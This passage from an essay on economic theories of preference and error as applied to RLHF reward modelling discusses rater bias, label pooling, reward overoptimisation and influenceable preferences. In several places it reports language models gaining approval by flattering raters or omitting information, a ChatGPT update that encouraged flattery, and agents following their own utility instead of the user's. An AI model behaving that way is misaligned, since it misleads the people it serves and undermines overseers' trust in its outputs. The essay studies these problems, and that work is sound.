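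*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines one belief that raters can get wrong, their estimate of how capable the agent is. Suppose a rater prefers a short road along a cliff to a longer inland road because she assumes the car drives perfectly. If the trained car is clumsy, it may take the cliff road she preferred and drive off the edge.

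To test whether such beliefs matter, researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving. Those who saw the car crash favoured caution more. The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither differed clearly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis also included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

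In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid with cliffs and varied how often it moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, it did better if the simulated rater knew this (scoring −7.36) than if the rater assumed it never did (−8.45). But accurate beliefs didn't always help. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.11 with a rater who thought it never did and 1.47 with one who knew.

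Their remedy is to show raters typical examples of what the agent can currently do. Like Norma with her box of fruit, the rater keeps her tastes and corrects a false belief. This is less intrusive than reinterpreting her choices afterwards, but it helps only with errors that come from misjudging the agent.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do reinterpret choices afterwards. They add a weight w to the logit rule:

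P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−w(r(A) − r(B))))

A comparison with a weight near 0 has almost no effect on the scores. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and the weight is

w = 1/(1 + exp(k(D − θ)))

The threshold θ is the probability of bias at which a choice loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice gets a weight of 0.02 if it is 90% likely to be biased and 0.98 if it is 10% likely to be.

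Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who cares deeply about social justice, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on those choices with a fixed weight gave the right answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted weights, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before either kind of training.

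The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed weight for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but it hardly changed for the four recognised less than 55% of the time.

This works well for Linda, where logic settles which answer is wrong. Applied to length, the same method could replace the raters' bias with the judge's. In the earlier example, raters split 60:40 over equally good answers. If the judge puts the probability of bias at 90% for each choice of the longer answer and 10% for each choice of the shorter one, then with the same k and θ the fitted gap becomes about 4.3 in favour of the *shorter* answer, when it should be zero.

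Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that biases can hide, which is also the premise of preference purification. They acknowledge that letting an AI system overrule people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-established experiments show that people choose less rationally. Those experiments don't always settle what is an error. For example, Horter and colleagues correct for the gambler's fallacy, but betting against a streak isn't always a mistake.

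### Clicks and considered wishes

Developers could look for better evidence of what people want instead of correcting people's choices. Online platforms have mostly relied on what users do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

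In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each item she views takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. While she is still interested, an item is worth v to her considered side, and after each one there is a probability q that her interest continues. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to her impulsive side, and then she moves on to the next one whether or not she wants to. Her expected benefit from a visit, and the number of items she views, are

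benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The second term in each line covers the time she keeps scrolling after losing interest. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
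| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that measures only how much she views can't distinguish the last two rows. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, she views more until her visits do her no good at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, viewing peaks at exactly that point. If the content becomes any more compulsive, she stops coming. Becker and Murphy explained quitting "cold turkey" by a stock of past consumption, but this user quits without such a stock.

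The platform in the model tries to make the user happy but fails because it treats her behaviour as her preference. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that a platform needs to model the conflict in the user's mind, so that it can work out why she kept scrolling as well as predict that she will. A little evidence beyond viewing time could help. However, their model assumes that the user's considered preferences are what she really wants.

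### Showing or telling

People could also just say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared instructions with choices in an experiment with 267 American adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a participant's choices, and another saw only the instructions. The agents then predicted the participant's choices from 13 new pairs.

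The agent that saw the participant's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that saw the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the participant. The difference between the first two is less than half a question in 13. But choices take little effort to collect, and as few as two were as useful as the written instructions if they weren't too easy.

The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Instructions also worked less well for people whose choices showed the patterns Allais had described. Each extra pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated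 preferences, which are harder to put into words.

Participants weren't good at telling which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them and one was better, 56% picked the better one, which is not clearly different from guessing.

Ellis and Huang scored the agents by what participants went on to choose, so an agent that reproduced a participant's mistake got credit for it. The experiment therefore tests prediction well, but it can't show which agent would leave people better off. Ellis and Huang note that the comparison becomes harder when people state one preference and act on another, for example because of present bias. Agents already have to resolve such conflicts. When an agent saw both the choices and the instructions, and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

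## Which of the economists' arguments hold for reward modelling, and which fail?

Economists developed their arguments about tastes and errors for people who choose for themselves and live with the results, whereas reward models learn from raters who compare answers that other people will read. Some of the arguments still hold in this setting, but others depend on conditions that it doesn't meet. The question affects most research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that most alignment papers in its sample use a utility-maximisation framework.

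### Predicting the raters doesn't show that users are better off

The economists' argument that predicting choices well doesn't show what makes people better off also holds for reward models. A reward model can predict every choice and still have a mistake built into it, like the utility function fitted to Norma's choice between boxes of fruit.

A developer could reply that nobody asked the raters about welfare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters typically judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as following instructions or avoiding harm, rather than report what they would want as users. On this view, the reward model measures how well answers meet the standard, and developers need not treat its scores as anyone's utility.

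This is a better description of what raters do, and it makes some errors easier to find. Whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug is a matter of fact, like the value of the coins in Thaler's jar. But predicting raters' picks doesn't show that they applied the standard correctly, or that they all used the same one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An average of these raters' picks doesn't measure any one of those qualities.

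### Finding errors takes more than the picks

The argument that a choice alone can't show whether it is an error also holds. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue against revealed preference. It adds that economists' fixes, such as leaving out choices people make under distorting conditions, rely on an outside judgement about which conditions distort choices.

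Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing raters for consistency, for example by repeating a question in a later session or changing its wording. In two sets of rater data, they found that inconsistency was common and systematic. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Developers should take this seriously, but the tests, like the weak axiom, only detect inconsistency. A rater who always picks the padded answer passes every test, and so does one who always reads "helpful" as "informative". The 18.6% shows how much depends on the decision to filter, but the new verdicts could still be wrong.

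Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system would then give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This assumption might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because it makes the anti-rational explanations unlikely from the start. The economists said an assumption of this kind, which can't be inferred from choices alone, would be necessary.

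### One rater, two screens

Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* ranks one option above another only if a person never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into one company's shares, and a language model writes three answers. One encourages her, one explains the risks, and one contradicts itself. A rater compares the answers in pairs on a plain screen, then again on a screen that makes him check each claim before he picks.

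| Pair | Plain screen | Screen with checks | Ranking by P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheering, muddled | Cheering | Cheering | Cheering above muddled |
| Careful, muddled | Careful | Careful | Careful above muddled |
| Cheering, careful | Cheering | Careful | None |

A reward model has to give every answer a number, so it can't leave the last pair unranked, and its ranking depends on the share of labels developers collected on each screen. If half the labels for that pair come from each screen, the two answers get the same score. If 80% come from the plain screen, the cheering answer scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, more. If 80% come from the other screen, it scores about 1.4 points less.

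The developers could discard the choices made on the plain screen. Bernheim would accept this if the rater had missed a false claim on that screen. Discarding the choices would be harder to justify if both answers were accurate and the rater valued encouragement more when he wasn't checking facts.

P* also needs adapting to work on real labels. A rater who clicks the wrong answer once in 100 comparisons has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 without a slip, and a single slip removes a ranking. The "never" in its definition therefore has to become "almost never". Raters also usually compare pairs, whereas the proof that P* can't go in a circle needs choices from larger menus.

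### The model still has to answer

The argument for leaving two options unranked holds as a statement about the evidence but fails as a rule for what to do. An economist can decline to rank them, but a language model asked the savings question has to respond somehow. Refusing is also a response, and it may be the worst one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a test that resembles P*. A system passes only if it does at least as well as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the user might come to have. In some of the paper's examples, the only system that passes is one that does nothing. Carroll and colleagues say developers in this position might ask whether to build the system at all.

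Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant should tell people when a choice is hard, help them understand it, and not pretend to know which option is best. One of their examples is whether to stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move somewhere with material security but no political freedom. Their advice is good for large decisions, and the answer about savings could include both the encouragement and the risks. But the answer has to present one of them first, and that order also frames the choice.

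Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a case for postponing the decision. Developers would train a system to estimate probabilities accurately and apply preferences only afterwards. For example, a filter might estimate the chance that an answer is harmful and block the answer if that chance exceeds

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

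If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the two later become equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and nobody has to retrain the filter.

Building the nine-to-one weighting into training can make the filter learn less. Suppose half of all answers have a 5% chance of being harmful and half have a 25% chance. A filter that can tell them apart lets the first group through and blocks the second. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed harmful answer as 9, its average loss is 0.60 per answer. A filter that has learned to score everything at 15% does best by blocking everything, which gives an average loss of 0.85.

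Gans proves that training without preferences does at least as well for every later decision as training with them. The proof requires, roughly, that the preference weighting reduce the benefit of having the filter distinguish cases, and some common weightings don't meet this condition. People also have to use the probabilities properly, and Gans cites radiologists who overrode AI estimates after being told they were well calibrated. If using probabilities takes too much effort, building the preferences in can be better.

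RLHF trains preferences into the language model. In Gans's model, this helps when the goal is fixed and the reward model is right, but it reduces flexibility when goals vary. A language model trained hard to be encouraging may almost stop writing careful answers, and then a user who wants one can't get it by choosing among drafts. Keeping preferences out of training and filtering the drafts afterwards preserves those options. The dispute about errors remains, though, because someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and the filter may learn that from raters.

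### Perhaps there is no preference to recover

Infante and colleagues argued that economists had no reason to expect that people would choose consistently if they made no errors. Their criticism applies to raters too, especially on questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Raters may do much the same when scoring a routine greeting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist, and think "preference" may be a convenient word for a mix of habits, norms and duties.

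A developer can answer that scores don't require raters to have a finished ranking in mind. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the logit rule turns into a score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when her answers vary because different considerations come to mind. But the fitted gap would also be 1.1 if she picked A 75% of the time because it was usually on the left.

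The criticism is weaker when one answer is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters probably have stable preferences in such cases, so developers have more reason to worry about ratings of political neutrality than about ratings of arithmetic.

### "It predicts well enough"

Stigler and Becker asked economists to judge an assumption by how useful it was. A model that is wrong about why people smoke can still forecast sales after a small tax rise, as long as smokers go on behaving as before. This defence fails for reward models because developers use the scores to change the answers that the reward model then scores.

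Gans represents a flawed reward as a mixture of true quality and some irrelevant feature that raters also reward. Suppose the feature is polish, quality is the chance that an answer is acceptable, and

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × polish

The last four columns give the share of each kind of answer as developers push harder for high scores. (The push is s in the earlier formula for what training does to an answer's frequency.)

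| Kind of answer | Quality | Polish | Score | Before training | Push of 10 | Push of 100 | Push of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 50% | 96% | 48% | 2% |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 49% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Slick | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 1% | 3% | 52% | 98% |
| **Acceptable answers overall** | | | | 50% | 88% | 59% | 31% |

Before training, when two answers differ in kind, the score ranks them correctly 98% of the time. Training moderately toward a higher score helps a great deal, but training too strongly makes a rare kind of answer the usual kind, and users end up with fewer acceptable answers than before training.

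Developers can limit how strongly they optimise for the reward, which Gans recommends when goals may shift or the reward may be wrong. They can also ask raters to compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model. Retraining helps if the reward model predicted the raters' judgements incorrectly. If the raters themselves are impressed by polish, they will repeat the mistake in the new comparisons.

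### "People learn from their own mistakes"

One reason to trust repeated choices is that people experience the results and can choose differently next time. A shopper who buys bad coffee tastes it and can buy another brand next week. This reason is weak for cigarettes, whose worst effects take decades to appear, and weaker still for raters. A rater who approves bad advice about savings loses no money and never finds out what happened to the user's savings.

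Labels also come from many raters, so there may be no single chooser who learns anything. Rawat warns that when developers pool labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained system follows a hidden rule for combining their preferences, and the result may not match what society wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of pooling labels amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that counts how many other answers each answer beats in each rater's ranking and adds up the counts.

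Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, for a total of 120 wins. B beats A 40 times and C 100 times, for a total of 140. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model scores B highest, although 60% of them prefer A to B. The model is in effect using a voting rule that ranks answers by total wins, even if nobody chose that rule or knew about it.

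Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an answer could harm, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. In their example, a group of raters mostly fails to notice demeaning stereotypes, so a system trained on the group's labels will almost certainly cause harm.

Users who rate their own conversations may live with the consequences of the advice, but they usually give a thumbs-up before they know how it turned out. An update to ChatGPT showed that such ratings can encourage flattery. Asking users again some weeks later would bring them closer to the shopper's position.

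### "Tastes are fixed"

Stigler and Becker assumed that tastes stay the same for life. That assumption is dangerous in a system that can change the people it learns from, whatever its merits in economics. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Each one is worth −100 to him at first, but seeing one turns him into a believer, and after that each is worth +100.

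If each step is scored by what Bob thinks at the time, showing him conspiracies for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, while showing him nothing earns 0. What the system should do depends on whether it serves Bob's original preferences or the ones he has after seeing the conspiracies.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows conspiracies if it plans at least three steps ahead |
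| Bob's at the end | Shows conspiracies even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Shows none, but would keep showing them to a Bob who already believed |
| Every judgement he could come to hold | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either can lead to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They think standard RLHF is closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A language model could then score well by winning the rater over, for instance by flattering them or leaving something out.

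Serving the original preferences isn't safe either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that serves the ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. This is Rasmusen's objection to letting the earliest self decide. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, since clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later.

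Stigler and Becker could answer, as they did about advertising, that Bob's tastes are the same and only his beliefs have changed. On this natural reading, Bob always wanted the truth and the system misled him, so his later approval is an error. But suppose the system plays opera to a man who dislikes it until he has heard enough to love it. The numbers could be identical, and many people would be glad for him. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that a new story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

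So someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, even if we assume tastes are fixed. A company that profits from Bob's new habits is badly placed to make that judgement.

### "Choices are the only evidence"

Gul and Pesendorfer wanted economics to rely on choices alone, but a language model can also ask a user what she wants, explain what an option involves and ask again. A few more lines of conversation may show whether a choice rests on a misunderstanding, which economists need an experiment to find out. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

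Reward modellers therefore have little reason to restrict the evidence to choices, but what people say needs checking too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people often answer survey questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering "I don't know" as an option changes the results dramatically. A system that explains before it asks again can also talk a user into an answer. Developers could test for this by giving each user one of several equally accurate explanations and comparing the answers.

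Choice data may be more useful for studying the AI agent than for studying the user. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that chooses on a user's behalf. The probability that it picks x is

α × u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) × v(x)/Σv(y)

where the sums cover every option on offer. The user's utility is u and the agent's own is v. (Each fraction is the logit rule in another form, with u or v equal to the exponential of a score.) Compliance is α, the probability that the agent follows the user's utility instead of its own. Alignment is how similar u and v are.

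Suleymanov's numbers can be applied to an agent that books hotels. The user's utilities for cheap, central and luxury hotels are in the ratio 3:2:1, the agent's are in the ratio 1:2:3, and α is one half.

| | All three available (cheap, central, luxury) | Luxury sold out (cheap, central) |
|---|---|---|
| User's choices | 50%, 33%, 17% | 60%, 40% |
| Agent's choices on its own (nobody sees these) | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 67% |
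| Agent's choices for the user | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 53% |

Under a single logit rule, the ratio of cheap to central bookings would stay the same when the luxury hotel sold out. Here it moves from 1:1 to 7:8, so two different utilities must be at work. Write A for the agent's shares when it acts for the user and H for the user's, with 3 or 2 for the number of hotels available. Then α is Δ/Φ, where

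Δ = A₃(cheap)A₂(central) − A₃(central)A₂(cheap)

Φ = A₃(cheap)H₂(central) − A₃(central)H₂(cheap) + H₃(cheap)A₂(central) − H₃(central)A₂(cheap)

These come to 1/45 and 2/45, which gives the correct α of one half. The analyst can then subtract the user's part from the agent's choices and recover v.

If the agent always chooses exactly as the user would, nobody can tell whether it shares her preferences or only defers to them. A small drop in compliance is harmless if the agent shares her preferences, but may be harmful if it doesn't. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can usually recover both utilities if there are at least four options, but can't tell which is the agent's and which is the user's, because an agent that complies three-quarters of the time looks the same as one that complies a quarter of the time with the two utilities swapped.

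Suleymanov's method can show that an agent departs from a user's choices, but not whether those choices are good for her. It assumes that she follows the logit rule, so any error she makes regularly becomes part of her utility function u, and an agent perfectly aligned with u would repeat the error.

### Who may overrule the user?

Some economists advise respecting people's choices rather than correcting them. Developers can't follow this advice simply by leaving the feedback uncorrected. They interpret raters' choices when they pool those made on two different screens, drop inconsistent raters or fit a logit rule, and a different interpretation would have produced a different model.

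Reward model developers still have reason to hesitate before correcting people. Smokers can see a cigarette tax and vote against the politicians who passed it, but a correction inside a reward model can affect every user at once without most of them knowing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes the complaint that RLHF relies on "a prescriptive set of values curated by a small set of AI researchers". Well-meant rules can also go wrong on a large scale. Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

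Instead of aiming to match preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an AI system to standards for each role it plays, negotiated by the people affected. This at least makes the judgement explicit. But their standard for a good assistant includes respecting a person's autonomy and also allows her values to take priority over her immediate requests, and the two can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

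The assistant must again distinguish tastes from errors to decide which request expresses her values. Edelman and colleagues hope that richer models of value will separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads, though they say these models are still mostly theoretical.

For most requests, the assistant could remind Alice of what she said and then do as she asks. That corrects a lapse of memory and leaves the decision to her. This works less well here, because she asked in advance to be refused, like the people in the phone experiment who set limits they couldn't immediately override. If the assistant always complies after a reminder, it can't offer her the commitment she asked for.
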